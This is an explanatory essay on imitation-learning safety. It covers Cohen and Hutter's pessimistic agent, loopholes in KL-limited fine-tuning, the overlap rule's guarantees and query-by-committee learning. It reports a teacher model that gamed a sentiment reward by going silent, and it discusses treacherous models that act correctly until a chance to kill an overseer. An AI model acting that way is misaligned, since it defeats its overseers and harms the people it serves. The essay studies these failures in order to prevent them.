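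An agent that chooses models by their combined share, with β at 0.95, considers only one model if that model has 96 percent of the weight. It ignores a rival with 4 percent, which the α test would keep at an α of 0.005. With a thousand equally weighted models, the agent has to consider 951 of them, while the imitator's α test would keep only 200. The share test therefore protects less than the α test against one dominant wrong model, but more when the weight is spread thinly.

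The worst-case calculation lets the agent avoid disasters that its designers never described. For any event that has not happened yet, there is a world-model that matches the true world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Both models fit the observations so far equally well, so the zero-reward model keeps a constant fraction of the true model's weight. If β is close enough to one, the agent includes the zero-reward model, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan, or defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. This works only for events simple enough for the world-models to detect. Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary, which they call "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", that the probability of the agent ever doing something the mentor would never do goes to zero as β approaches one.

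The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from the posterior and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It asks if this exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin. It therefore asks when the mentor may know how to do better, and unlike the imitator, it does not ask merely because its models disagree about what the mentor would do.

The agent also doesn't end up behaving like the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives ½. No matter how close β is to one, the agent chooses heads more than half of the time in the long run, so an observer who kept count would eventually notice the difference. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether enough pessimism would make the agent indistinguishable from its mentor, and this example shows that it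 doesn't. They don't treat this as a fault, since heads gives the higher reward. The 2022 imitator has no reward to pursue, and once the models in its top set agree that the mentor chooses heads and tails with equal probability, it does the same.

### Why closeness to a mixture is not enough

Engineers often want a system that earns more reward than a human would but still avoids what the human would never do. They commonly let it optimize reward while limiting its KL divergence from a *base policy* that predicts human behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the standard way to fine-tune language models and argues that it becomes unreliable when the base policy is a Bayesian mixture.

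One problem is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose that Ruth would never wire money to a stranger, but the mixture has little evidence about such requests and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The mixture is still an excellent predictor of Ruth, with a divergence of only 0.0014 bits between her policy and its own. An optimizer that copied the mixture exactly would have zero divergence from it, but would wire the money once in a thousand requests, so its divergence from Ruth would be infinite. If wiring money earned a high reward, the optimizer could do it every time, and this would add log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to its divergence from the mixture only once.

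For a mixture over all computable policies, Cohen and colleagues prove that such loopholes always exist and stay cheap:

1. Take any model of the human and an event that has never happened. There is a second model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then follows a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The program for the second model is only a little longer, by Δ bits, because it needs only a description of the event, the reward and a few other details. Its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
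3. The two models make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data changes this ratio.
4. When the event happens, the mixture therefore gives at least a 2^−Δ share of its weight to models that predict the reward-seeking policy. The optimizer can switch to that policy for at most about Δ bits in total.

These altered models are the treacherous models of the earlier argument, except that here it is the optimizer that exploits them. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen, and the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

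Total variation distance would be an even worse limit than KL divergence. With a total variation limit, the optimizer raises the probability of reward-maximising actions only, even if the base policy copies the human perfectly. If the limit is 0.05, it could move 5 percent of the probability to an action the human would never take. A finite KL budget at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

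### The silent teacher

To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the base policy. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The teacher could diverge from the base policy by a fixed total per conversation, either 10 or 20 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

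The teacher learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get empty replies from the student, which count as neutral and earn a reward of 0.5. Silence is improbable at the start of a conversation, so the teacher used much of its allowed divergence from the base policy in the first few turns. After that, silence became likely under the base policy, and continuing it added very little divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the same length of text. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't force empty replies every time, but it had moderate success.

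A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the base policy does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind the training data has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the trained teacher moved further from the people who wrote the text than from the model of those people. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the base policy's conversations to those of the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time and to those of the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time. When the conversation was longer but the total budget was the same, empty messages were about as frequent as in the shorter conversation with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

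The experiment supports only part of the theory, by showing that an optimizer can easily steer a predictive model into a simple behavior that people rarely show. It does not test the claim that the most rewarding policies are simple. Silence was probably the best policy for this reward, but that is not why it is simple. Cohen and colleagues also drew their results from only six trained teachers, after discarding a seventh that had learned to earn much less reward than the others. Mixtral is also only loosely comparable to a Bayesian mixture.

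### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

Their remedy replaces the mixture with the overlap rule's lowest probabilities. If the top set contains the true model of the human, the new base policy gives every action at most the human's own probability. Lower base probabilities make the KL divergence larger, so any policy within a given budget of this base is also within that budget of the human. If Ruth would never wire money to a stranger, the lowest probability is zero, and no finite budget allows the transfer. The altered models created the loophole by adding probability to the reward-seeking policy in the mixture, but they can only lower probabilities in the new base policy.

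Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change of principle. Limiting divergence from a mixture amounts to "don't do anything you know I would never do", and the mixture is too uncertain about new situations to rule much out. The overlap rule changes the principle to "don't do anything I might never do", so doubt about whether the human would take an action counts against it.

This can leave the optimizer with no permitted action. If the models in the top set disagree completely, each action gets zero probability from at least one of them, so every policy is infinitely far from the base. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act, and ideally a human makes the decision instead. Counting an interrupted run as worth zero encourages the optimizer to act whenever it can stay within its budget.

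The paper names two further drawbacks. A system that must stay close to what a human might do can't make full use of abilities far beyond a human's, and the paper aims only for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic. The remedy is also untested. Mixtral was ready to use as an ordinary predictor, but nobody knew how to approximate the set of most probable models for a language model, so the experiment has no teacher that follows the "mightn't" rule to compare with the teachers that never ask.

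## Guarantees of the rule that asks on any dissent

Cohen and colleagues prove five results about the imitator that uses the overlap rule. All five assume that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the models and has a positive prior weight, w. The bounds also depend on A, the number of possible actions, and on θₜ, the probability that the imitator asks at step t. Four of them contain the same constant:

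s = A × (24/w + 12) / α³

| Guarantee | Bound | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions become rare | The expected sum of θₜ³ over all steps is at most s | None |
| The true model is in the top set at every step | The probability of this is at least 1 − α/w | None |
| The imitator's own choices approach the demonstrator's | The expected sum of the cubed gaps between their action probabilities is at most s / (1 − α/w) | α < w, and the true model stays in the top set |
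| Their histories drift apart slowly | The KL divergence over t steps is at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w) | As above, plus fairness |
| Unlikely events stay unlikely | If an event has probability b when the demonstrator always acts, its probability p under the imitator satisfies p × exp(−(t²s/p)^(1/3)) ≤ b | Fairness, and p counts only histories in which the true model stays in the top set |

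*Fairness* means that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whoever took it.

The first three results are useful only together, because an imitator that always asked would trivially satisfy the third. The second ensures that the condition in the third usually holds.

### Why the true model keeps its place

The proof of the second guarantee tracks the inverse of the true model's posterior weight. In the first dinner example, if Model A, which gives the Harbour a probability of 0.9, is the true model of Ruth, the inverse starts at 2 because A's weight is 0.5. If Ruth picks the Mill, A's weight falls to 0.125 and the inverse rises to 8. If she picks the Harbour, the weight rises to 0.75 and the inverse falls to 1.33. She picks the Mill with probability 0.1 and the Harbour with probability 0.9, so the inverse after her answer is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 on average, the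 same as before.

The same thing happens with any set of models. When the demonstrator takes action a, Bayes's rule multiplies the inverse weight by P̄(a)/P(a), where P̄ is the mixture and P is the true model. The demonstrator takes that action with probability P(a), so P(a) cancels, and the expected multiplier is the sum of P̄(a) over the actions the demonstrator might take, which is at most one. When the imitator acts by itself, no weight changes. The inverse weight is therefore a *supermartingale*, meaning that it never rises on average.

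By *Ville's inequality*, a supermartingale that is never negative is unlikely to climb far above its starting value. For example, a gambler who starts with $2, never borrows, and plays only fair or unfavorable games has at most a 1 percent chance of ever holding $200, because a higher chance would make the average outcome more than $2. The inverse of the true model's weight starts at 1/w, so its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α/w. Until it does, the true model's weight is above α, which puts it in the top set because the models ranked at or above it have a total weight of at most 1.

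In the travel-agency simulation, α is 10⁻¹⁴ and w is 1/531,441. The chance that the true model ever drops out is therefore at most 5.3 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in 188 million, however long the run lasts.

The argument behind this guarantee predates the imitator. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) proves that the odds against the true hypothesis form a supermartingale when a learner chooses its questions to an expert. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight to show that this weight stays above some positive constant with probability one, but it does not give the constant's size. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives an explicit bound by proving that, for any δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below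 δ times its prior weight, with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting δ to α/w gives the imitator's guarantee.

This argument holds for any imitator that updates its weights by Bayes's rule and decides whether to ask based on what has happened so far, not only for one that uses the overlap rule. An imitator that used a committee or a margin would be just as unlikely to lose the true model. Under the overlap rule, however, the true model can block an action by itself.

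michaelcohen used the supermartingale on the forum to answer a commenter who feared that treacherous models would push the true model out of the top set. Treacherous models that copy the true model's predictions exactly cannot gain on it, so they can outrank it only if the prior already favored them, or if it tied them with the true model and the tie-break went their way.

### Why the models in the top set come to agree

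Even with the true model in the top set, the imitator would never stop asking if the other models there kept disagreeing with it. Cohen and colleagues begin with an easier case, in which the learner sees every choice the demonstrator makes. They first show that averages over the heaviest models converge to the truth, and then derive the same for each of those models. The result for averages extends earlier work by Poland and Hutter on the single heaviest model.

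1. Give each model a score, which is its prior weight times the probability it gave to all the answers so far. Add up the scores of the n models that score highest. For n = 1, before Ruth's first answer, this total is 0.5, from Model A. If she picks the Harbour, A still leads with 0.45, and if she picks the Mill, C leads with 0.225. The two possible totals add up to 0.675, which is 35 percent more than 0.5. This excess appears because the leading model can depend on the answer.
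2. The excess has a limited lifetime total. The combined score is always at least w times the probability that the true model gave to the answers. The expected excess at any step is therefore at most 1/w times the growth, at that step, of the scores added up over all possible histories. That sum can never grow beyond one, so the expected excess over all steps is at most 1/w.
3. Dividing the total after an answer by the total before it gives something close to a prediction of that answer, except that the predictions add up to more than one by exactly the excess. Scaling them down gives proper probabilities. The learner can also simply average the predictions of the n heaviest models, weighted by their posterior weights. Each of these two versions differs from the unscaled one by at most 1/w in total over the learner's lifetime.
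4. The KL divergence between the true model and the scaled version nearly cancels from one step to the next. What remains, over all steps, is at most 1/w + ln(1/w).
5. Together, the last two steps limit the squared errors of the weighted average. Added up over all actions and all steps, they come to at most 6/w + 3 in expectation, whatever the value of n.
6. The average of the top n models is a blend of model n and the average of the top n − 1. If both averages are close to the truth, model n must be close too, unless its share of the blend is tiny. With a share of 0.005, errors of 0.001 in the two averages still leave room for an error of about 0.4 in model n. In the top set every share is at least α, so squared errors grow by a factor of at most about 1/α².
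7. The top set has at most 1/α members, and adding up their errors contributes one more factor of 1/α. The final bound on the squared errors is (24/w + 12)/α³.

If the imitator saw every choice, the sum of θₜ² would be at most A times this bound, which is s. Cohen and Hutter had proved a similar result for their pessimistic agent, that the largest distance between the true model and any model in the agent's top set tends to zero with probability one. That result describes only the limit, so it gives no bound on the earlier errors.

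### From squares to cubes

An imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks. Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the whole record as a single sequence to predict, including who acted at each step and how the environment responded. Each candidate predictor uses a different model of the demonstrator. The candidates all make the same predictions about whether the imitator will ask, what it will do by itself and what the environment will do next. They can differ only in their predictions of the demonstrator's answers.

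At step t, the disagreement has size θₜ, and the imitator asks with probability θₜ. Asking gets an answer that can correct the disagreement and adds θₜ² to the total, so the expected contribution is θₜ × θₜ² = θₜ³. The sum of these cubes is at most s. A disagreement of 0.5 adds 0.125 to this sum, but one of 0.01 adds only a millionth. Small disagreements can therefore last for a very long time, because the imitator rarely asks about them.

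A finite sum of cubes doesn't mean a finite number of questions. Suppose that θₜ is 1/√t. The cubes add up to about 2.6 over all time, but the expected number of questions reaches about 2,000 by step one million and keeps growing. In general, the expected number of questions in the first t steps is at most

s^(1/3) × t^(2/3)

so the average rate of asking must fall at least as fast as t^(−1/3) in the long run. In their sketch of the proof of the fifth result, Cohen and colleagues give this growth as t². This appears to be a slip, since their detailed derivation has t^(2/3), and the sum of t probabilities can never be more than t.

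For the travel agency, which has 17 actions (16 combinations of features, plus doing nothing), s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Over the simulation's 32,768 steps, the bound on the number of questions is about 6 × 10¹⁹, while the imitator asked about 487. The bound falls below one question per step only after about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps.

Most of this constant comes from α, since 1/α³ alone is 10⁴². Halving α halves the limit on the chance of losing the true model, but it multiplies s by eight and doubles the limit on the number of questions. If the programmers set α at a fixed fraction of w, s grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w. How much of this dependence any rule could avoid is a separate question. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α unfortunate. They found only a circuitous route to a bound and don't know whether a better one exists.

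The observed number of questions is far below the bound, so the proof's estimates must be very loose. The travel agency is also an easy case, whereas the proof has to cover sets of models in which each answer eliminates only one rival.

### Matching the actions and the histories

While the true model is in the top set, the imitator's probability of taking any given action without asking is at most the demonstrator's. The differences sum over all actions to θₜ, the probability of asking. The third guarantee follows because the gaps summed in it are the probabilities of asking. Dividing by 1 − α/w accounts for the histories in which the true model drops out of the top set.

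The actions that actually happen come partly from the imitator and partly from the demonstrator. The total probability of action a is

minᵢ Pᵢ(a) + θₜ P(a) ≤ (1 + θₜ) × P(a)

where P is the true model and the minimum is over the top set. Suppose Ruth picks the Harbour with a probability of 0.60, as the true model predicts, and the top set also contains a model that gives the Harbour 0.01. As before, the assistant books the Mill by itself with a probability of 0.40 and asks with a probability of 0.59. When it asks, Ruth follows her usual odds, so altogether she eats at the Mill with a probability of 0.40 + 0.59 × 0.40 = 0.636.

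She would go to the Mill only 40 percent of the time on her own, so the assistant has made it 1.59 times as likely, the most the inequality allows. Her answers are faithful, but the assistant acts alone mostly when the action is the Mill, because that is the only restaurant to which both models assign a reasonably high probability. The distortion shrinks as the wrong model loses weight and ends when that model leaves the top set.

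Cohen and colleagues' fourth guarantee bounds the sum of these distortions over whole histories. At each step, the KL divergence from the imitator's actions to the demonstrator's is at most ln(1 + θₜ), which is less than θₜ. In the example, the divergence is 0.11 nats, and these two limits are 0.46 and 0.59. The divergence over t steps is therefore at most about the expected number of questions, which gives the t^(2/3) in the guarantee.

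The divergence runs from the imitator to the demonstrator, so it would be infinite if the imitator could cause anything that the demonstrator never would. It can be finite even if the imitator never does some things that the demonstrator might do.

The bound on the divergence per step tends to zero, but the bound on the total divergence grows forever. When a commenter asked how much training data would bring the divergence below some small number, michaelcohen answered that no amount of data would bring his bound close to zero. In the silent-teacher experiment, a divergence of 10 nats was enough for a policy that people would hardly ever follow. A finite but large total rules out only events that the demonstrator would never cause.

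### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

Cohen and colleagues present the fifth guarantee as their main result. Multiplying the inequality over t steps shows that the imitator can make a history at most (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)…(1 + θₜ) times as probable, and this product is less than e raised to the sum of the θs. If that sum could never exceed 10, no event could become more than about 22,000 times as likely.

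But the limit on the sum holds only on average. An unlikely event may happen mainly in histories where the demonstrator's answers are very unusual and the imitator keeps asking for much longer than expected. Within an event of probability p, the expected sum of the cubes can be as large as s/p, so the expected sum of the θs can be as large as (t²s/p)^(1/3). Putting this into the exponent gives

p × exp(−(t²s/p)^(1/3)) ≤ b

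where b is the event's probability when the demonstrator always acts. As b gets smaller, the largest p that satisfies this inequality tends to zero, but very slowly. For tiny values of b it is roughly t²s divided by the cube of ln(1/b). Cohen and colleagues describe the improvement as polylogarithmic, meaning that it depends on a power of the logarithm of b.

If t²s were only 1,000, far below any realistic value, b would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻²³ to guarantee that p is at most 1 percent, and below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ to guarantee that it is at most 0.1 percent. For the travel agency after 32,768 steps, the formula gives a limit on p below 1 only if b is smaller than 1 divided by a number with about 27 quintillion digits.

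The bound also leaves out the histories in which the true model drops out of the top set. Covering them requires adding α/w to p, so the bound cannot be used to show that an event's probability is below α/w, however careful the demonstrator is. For the travel agency, α/w is 5.3 × 10⁻⁹.

The constant s drops out for actions that the demonstrator would never take. If P(a) is zero, then (1 + θₜ) × P(a) is also zero, so the imitator cannot take the action as long as the true model is in the top set. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take in the same situation, from the first step onwards. In the simulation, the chance that the imitator ever loses the second client by recommending a restaurant without a Michelin star is at most 5.3 × 10⁻⁹. This result follows from the second guarantee alone and is much more useful in practice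 than the fifth.

The difficult case is between these two, where the demonstrator would very rarely do something harmful. A commenter asked michaelcohen whether the imitator could keep the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's, for some small ε. michaelcohen thought it could but had not proved it. His closest bound had a constant factor of about 40 and depended on the prior weight of the truth. He was 75 percent confident that the weakness was in the proof technique, not the algorithm.

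### When it matters who took the action

The fourth and fifth guarantees compare the imitator's world with one in which the demonstrator takes every action. This comparison makes sense only if an action has the same effect whoever takes it, so Cohen and colleagues require fairness. Formally, the probability of the next observation and the demonstrator's choices may depend on all past actions and observations, but not on who chose those actions.

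A restaurant that turned away bookings made by software would be unfair in this sense. Ruth's evenings would change even if the assistant matched her choices perfectly, and Cohen and colleagues argue that the purpose of imitation is then unclear. Ruth would also be unfair if repeated questions annoyed her into picking restaurants at random. The first three guarantees still hold in such cases, since a model of Ruth can include the effect of the questions on her. They limit how far the assistant departs from what Ruth does after being questioned, not from what she would have done if nobody had asked her.

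One commenter under michaelcohen's post pointed out that a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference. Another noted that the approach doesn't deal with a model that does harm through the physical side effects of running it, whatever it predicts. michaelcohen agreed that this was worth noting. The overlap rule controls only which actions the imitator takes, so it doesn't protect against harm caused in other ways.

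### Ten billion models that turn at once

The third and fourth guarantees require α to be smaller than w, and the second is uninformative otherwise. In the comments under michaelcohen's post, Koen Holtman gave an example of what can go wrong. His models are planners that share an accurate predictor of the world, but each chooses actions to maximize its own reward function. The demonstrator keeps a hammer nearby and will smash the agent if it misbehaves. Every planner with the wrong reward function predicts this, so it chooses the action that the demonstrator expects. It also predicts when the demonstrator will be distracted, and at that moment all the wrong planners choose the same action, which kills the demonstrator. They begin to differ only afterwards, as each pursues its own reward.

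There are 10¹⁰ models with equal prior weight, and one of them is the true policy. They all predict the same actions until the fatal moment, so until then the weights stay equal and the imitator has no reason to ask.

If α is 10⁻⁴, the top set contains 10,000 of these models, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break because they are all tied. The true model has about a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If it is not, all 10,000 choose the fatal action, so the overlap is one and the imitator takes the action without asking. The second guarantee gives no protection here, because α/w is a million and the lower limit on the probability is therefore far below zero.

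If α is 10⁻¹¹, all 10¹⁰ models are in the top set, because even the last in the ranking holds 10⁻¹⁰ of the total weight. The true model gives the fatal action zero probability, so the imitator asks. The demonstrator takes a different action, which every other model had ruled out, so the true model now has all the weight. The second guarantee ensures only a 0.9 probability that the true model stays in the top set, but here it is certain to stay, since a model of a deterministic demonstrator never loses weight when it is right. The bound on the sum of cubes would be about 2 × 10⁴⁴ for each possible action, although the imitator needs to ask only one question.

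With the share test that Cohen and Hutter used for their pessimistic agent, setting β to 0.95 would keep about 9.5 billion of the models, with a 95 percent chance that the true one is among them. Guaranteeing that the true model is kept would require a β of at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. Holtman noticed this difference between the two tests and concluded that the α test accounts for much of the approach's safety.

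Holtman accepted that the approach works when α is below 1/10¹⁰, provided that the true policy is among the models. But designers may want a larger α so that the imitator learns faster, and they would then need a prior that ranks the true policy above the treacherous ones. He argued that a prior based on program length won't do this, since many reward functions are shorter to write down than the demonstrator's actual one.

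Holtman also considered what happens with the larger α after the demonstrator dies. The remaining models disagree about what the demonstrator will do next, so the imitator asks, but the dead demonstrator does nothing. Each question eliminates the models that predicted anything else, until every model left predicts inaction and the imitator stops acting. Since the paper proves that the imitator converges to the demonstrator, Holtman joked that the demonstrator must have intended to die all along.

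The third guarantee doesn't support that conclusion, because it requires α to be below w and because it compares the two policies only in the history that has actually happened, where both do nothing. The fourth and fifth guarantees compare whole histories, so they would count the death as a difference, but they also give no protection when α is this large. The first guarantee has no condition on α, so it still holds. The imitator's questions do become rare, because its models soon agree that the demonstrator will do nothing.

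## Asking when a sampled committee disagrees

The overlap rule makes an imitator ask questions because of models that are almost certainly wrong. In the travel-agency run, Cohen and colleagues' imitator kept asking about one client even though the true model already far outweighed every other model of that client's preferences. A committee of a few models, sampled in proportion to those weights, would nearly always consist of copies of the true model, so the imitator would hardly ever ask.

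Committees also take little compute, because the imitator needs only a few samples from its posterior, not a ranked list of every model that still matters. With a committee, the imitator tends to ask when an answer would be most informative. Suppose that all models are deterministic and models with a share F of the posterior weight predict that Ruth will pay a certain bill. Two models drawn at random disagree with probability 2F(1 − F), and her answer gives H(F) bits of information on average, where H(F) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities F and 1 − F. If the weight is evenly split, the imitator asks half the time and the answer gives one bit. If the split is 99 to 1, it asks 2 percent of the time and the answer gives an average of 0.08 bits.

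### Query by committee

The method comes from Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*. Their learner predicts yes-or-no answers, every model is deterministic, and one model is exactly right. Each answer therefore eliminates some models and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. The learner repeats four steps:

1. Draw an even number of models at random from those that fit all the answers so far.
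2. Go through possible inputs until half of the committee predicts yes and the other half no.
3. Ask the teacher about that input.
4. Discard every model that the answer contradicts, and draw a new committee.

When a large committee's vote is even, the question splits the remaining models almost in half, so either answer gives nearly one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give on average.

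"Query by Committee" uses the game of high-low, in which a learner estimates a hidden threshold, as one of its two test cases. Suppose Ruth pays every bill up to some fixed limit between $0 and $1,000 and refuses anything above it. All limits in that range are equally likely, and so are all bill amounts. If she has paid a $300 bill and refused a $700 one, her limit lies between those two amounts. A committee of two models sampled from that range might have limits of $420 and $610. Both predict that she would pay a $200 bill, but they disagree about a $500 one, so the assistant asks only about the $500 bill.

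If Ruth decided every bill herself, most of her answers would soon be useless, because the assistant could already predict them. Its chance of a wrong prediction would fall only in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so it would need about 65 answers to reach 1 percent and about 6,700 to reach 0.01 percent. If the assistant asks only when a committee of two sampled models disagrees, each answer provides 0.84 bits of information on average, however narrow the remaining range is. It then needs only about 6 questions to reach 1 percent and 14 to reach 0.01 percent.

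Seung and colleagues found the same pattern for the perceptron, a simple neural network that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The information gained per question approached a constant above zero, and the error fell exponentially. Early in training, however, a committee of two did only about as well as a learner that asked about random inputs. Finding questions also took longer as the committee members improved, because they disagreed on fewer inputs. The slower search matters little to an imitator that asks only about the decision it currently faces.

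### The theorem of Freund and colleagues

Seung and colleagues left open whether the exponential fall was general. In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (1997), Freund, Seung and colleagues proved that it holds for a broader class of problems. Their learner receives a stream of random inputs and draws two models for each one. It asks for the label if the models disagree, and stops learning after a long enough run of agreement.

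The theorem depends on two properties of the problem. One is the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs to which the models can give every possible combination of labels. For Ruth's spending limit d is 1, since no limit would make her refuse a small bill and pay a larger one. The other is a floor g on the information in a question. Whatever the learner has seen so far, its next question must be worth more than g bits on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then stops with an error rate below ε, after seeing fewer than m₀ inputs and asking for fewer than n₀ labels:

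m₀ = max( 4d/(eδ), (160(d + 1)/(gε)) × max(6, ln(80(d + 1)/(εδ²g)))² )

n₀ = (10(d + 1)/g) × ln(4m₀/δ)

The number of inputs grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, but the number of labels grows only with log(1/ε). For the spending limit, with g = 0.84 and δ = 0.01, an error rate of 1 percent needs at most 14 million bills and 534 questions, and an error rate of 0.01 percent needs at most 2.1 billion bills and 654 questions. Both bounds on questions are far above the 6 and 14 that the game takes, so the theorem is informative about how fast the numbers grow but not about their actual size.

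The proof compares two running totals of information:

1. If the learner saw the label of every input, the labels of m inputs would very probably contain less than (d + 1) log₂(em/d) bits about the right model. For a million bills, that is about 43 bits.
2. Each question is worth more than g bits on average, so the information from questions grows in proportion to their number. It cannot exceed the information in all the labels, so the first million bills can prompt only about 50 questions.
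3. The gaps between questions must therefore get longer, and eventually one is long enough for the learner to stop.
4. The chance that two sampled models disagree is also the chance that one sampled model is wrong, because the true model was itself drawn from the prior and, given the answers so far, is distributed like any other draw from the posterior. A learner that has almost stopped asking is therefore almost always right.

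A lower bound on the information gained per question does not by itself guarantee few mistakes. Freund and colleagues give an example with two independent thresholds. Suppose Ruth has one limit for groceries and another for repairs. An assistant that could invent its own questions might ask about grocery bills twenty times in a row, gaining a full bit each time, and still be wrong about one repair bill in three. The committee avoids this because it chooses its questions from the bills that actually arrive, and its members would disagree on a third of the repair bills.

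Sampling helps most when the models have many dimensions. Freund and colleagues analyse a problem in which each model is a point in a ball and each input cuts the ball with a flat plane. As the number of dimensions grows, a random cut usually removes only a sliver of the volume and so gives almost no information. An imitator that asked whenever any model disagreed with the others would use most of its questions on such cuts. One that asks only when two sampled models disagree gains at least 0.672 bits per question in any number of dimensions. The guarantee is weaker for perceptrons, where the proven lower bound shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions and applies only after an initial phase in which the learner asks about every input.

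### Where an imitator departs from the theorem

The theorem assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and it measures error on that same distribution. But an imitator's actions change the situations it meets, so a long run of committee agreement on familiar evenings is weak evidence about a situation that one of the imitator's own bookings created.

The labels must also be noise-free, so that the learner can discard any model that an answer contradicts. Ruth chooses between restaurants at random, so she would eventually contradict every deterministic model of her. Freund and colleagues list random labels, corrupted labels, and the case in which none of the models is right as open problems.

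In a second version of the theorem, the learner's prior can be wrong, as long as it never understates the probability of any event by more than a factor of λ. The number of inputs then grows by a factor of about λ², but the number of labels increases only by a term proportional to the logarithm of λ.

The floor on information is harder to guarantee for an imitator. In the spending-limit game, there is always a bill near the middle of the remaining range to ask about, but an imitator's models may be a list of distinct programs. Once one of them holds nearly all the weight, no question can be expected to yield much information, even if the true model is among the rest.

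The theorem also measures errors after learning has stopped, whereas an imitator acts while it learns. Suppose the assistant follows the committee whenever its two members agree. Both members are wrong with probability F²(1 − F) + (1 − F)²F = F(1 − F), which is half the probability of asking. So even when every assumption of the theorem holds, a committee of two makes on average one mistake without asking for every two questions it asks.

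In the spending-limit game, asking whenever any committee member dissents is a much better trade-off. The table compares how many answers each approach needs to reach a given chance of a wrong prediction.

| Chance of a wrong prediction | Ruth decides every bill | Ask if any remaining limit dissents | Committee of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 65 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.01 percent | 6,665 | 16 | 14 |

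An assistant that asks whenever there is any dissent never pays a bill that Ruth would refuse. The committee asks one or two fewer questions, but makes about three mistakes on the way to the first level and seven on the way to the second. In the high-dimensional ball, the committee would save far more questions, but it would still make one mistake for every two questions saved.

### Random answers

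Freund and colleagues' proof did not cover random labels, but they cited experiments by Dagan and Engelson (1995), who used committees to train hidden Markov models, in which an unseen random process produces the data. In later work on classifiers, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan measured disagreement by vote entropy. Hino and Eguchi note that other committee methods used the average KL divergence from the mixture.

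In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) chose mutual information as the score, and called the method *Bayesian active learning by disagreement*, or BALD. Computing the expected fall in uncertainty directly requires a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question, or 2,000 posteriors for a thousand questions with two answers each. The equivalent difference of entropies needs only the current posterior. Houlsby and colleagues point out that a committee drawn from the posterior could use the same score instead of a vote, which would take its members' confidence into account.

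The tests used three artificial datasets and a range of real ones. The voting committee did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between the two classes, because its votes do not distinguish random labels from disagreement among its members. This weakness did little harm on most of the real data, which suggests that those labels contained little noise. Across all the classification tasks, BALD needed the fewest labels on average to come close to the accuracy of a learner trained on the full pool. The next best method needed a median of 1.4 more labels, even though it could see the test inputs in advance, and it took much longer to run.

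These experiments test how well the learner predicts after a given number of labels. The learner picks the best question from a pool, and skipping a question does no harm. An imitator has to decide whether to ask in one situation at a time, so it would need a threshold on the disagreement score. A dissenting model with little weight barely raises that score.

### Counting labels in imitation learning

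Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014), in *Active Imitation Learning*, study how much a learner that must also act can reduce an expert's work by choosing which questions to ask. The expert is deterministic. The learner can try out its own policies in a simulator, stop at any simulated state, and ask the expert what to do there.

Ordinary methods for choosing questions work badly here because they need a supply of the states that the expert would visit, and the learner can produce those only by asking the expert at every step. If it picks states from some other distribution, it may waste its questions. Judah and colleagues give the example of learning to balance a bicycle, where a learner that looks for uncertainty tends to choose states in which a fall is already unavoidable and asking what to do is pointless.

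Their algorithm, RAIL, works in rounds, one for each of the T steps in an episode. Each round runs the previous round's policy in the simulator, collects the states it visits, and trains a new policy on them, asking the expert about only selected states. The first state does not depend on the policy, so the first round can teach the learner to match the expert's first action. The states it reaches next then resemble the expert's, so the next round can extend the match by one step.

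If each policy errs at a rate of at most ε on the states it was trained on, each round adds at most Tε to the chance of departing from the expert. After T rounds the chance is at most T²ε. A single departure can lose the learner all the reward in an episode, which is at most T, so the total shortfall is at most T³ε. To keep the shortfall below a chosen level, the learner therefore needs an error rate in each round of that level divided by T³.

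A passive learner that watches complete demonstrations needs an error rate of only ε/T², but it has to see many more labels to reach it. Ignoring the dependence on the failure probability, the comparison is

O(T log(T³/ε)) labels for RAIL, against O(T³/ε) for passive learning

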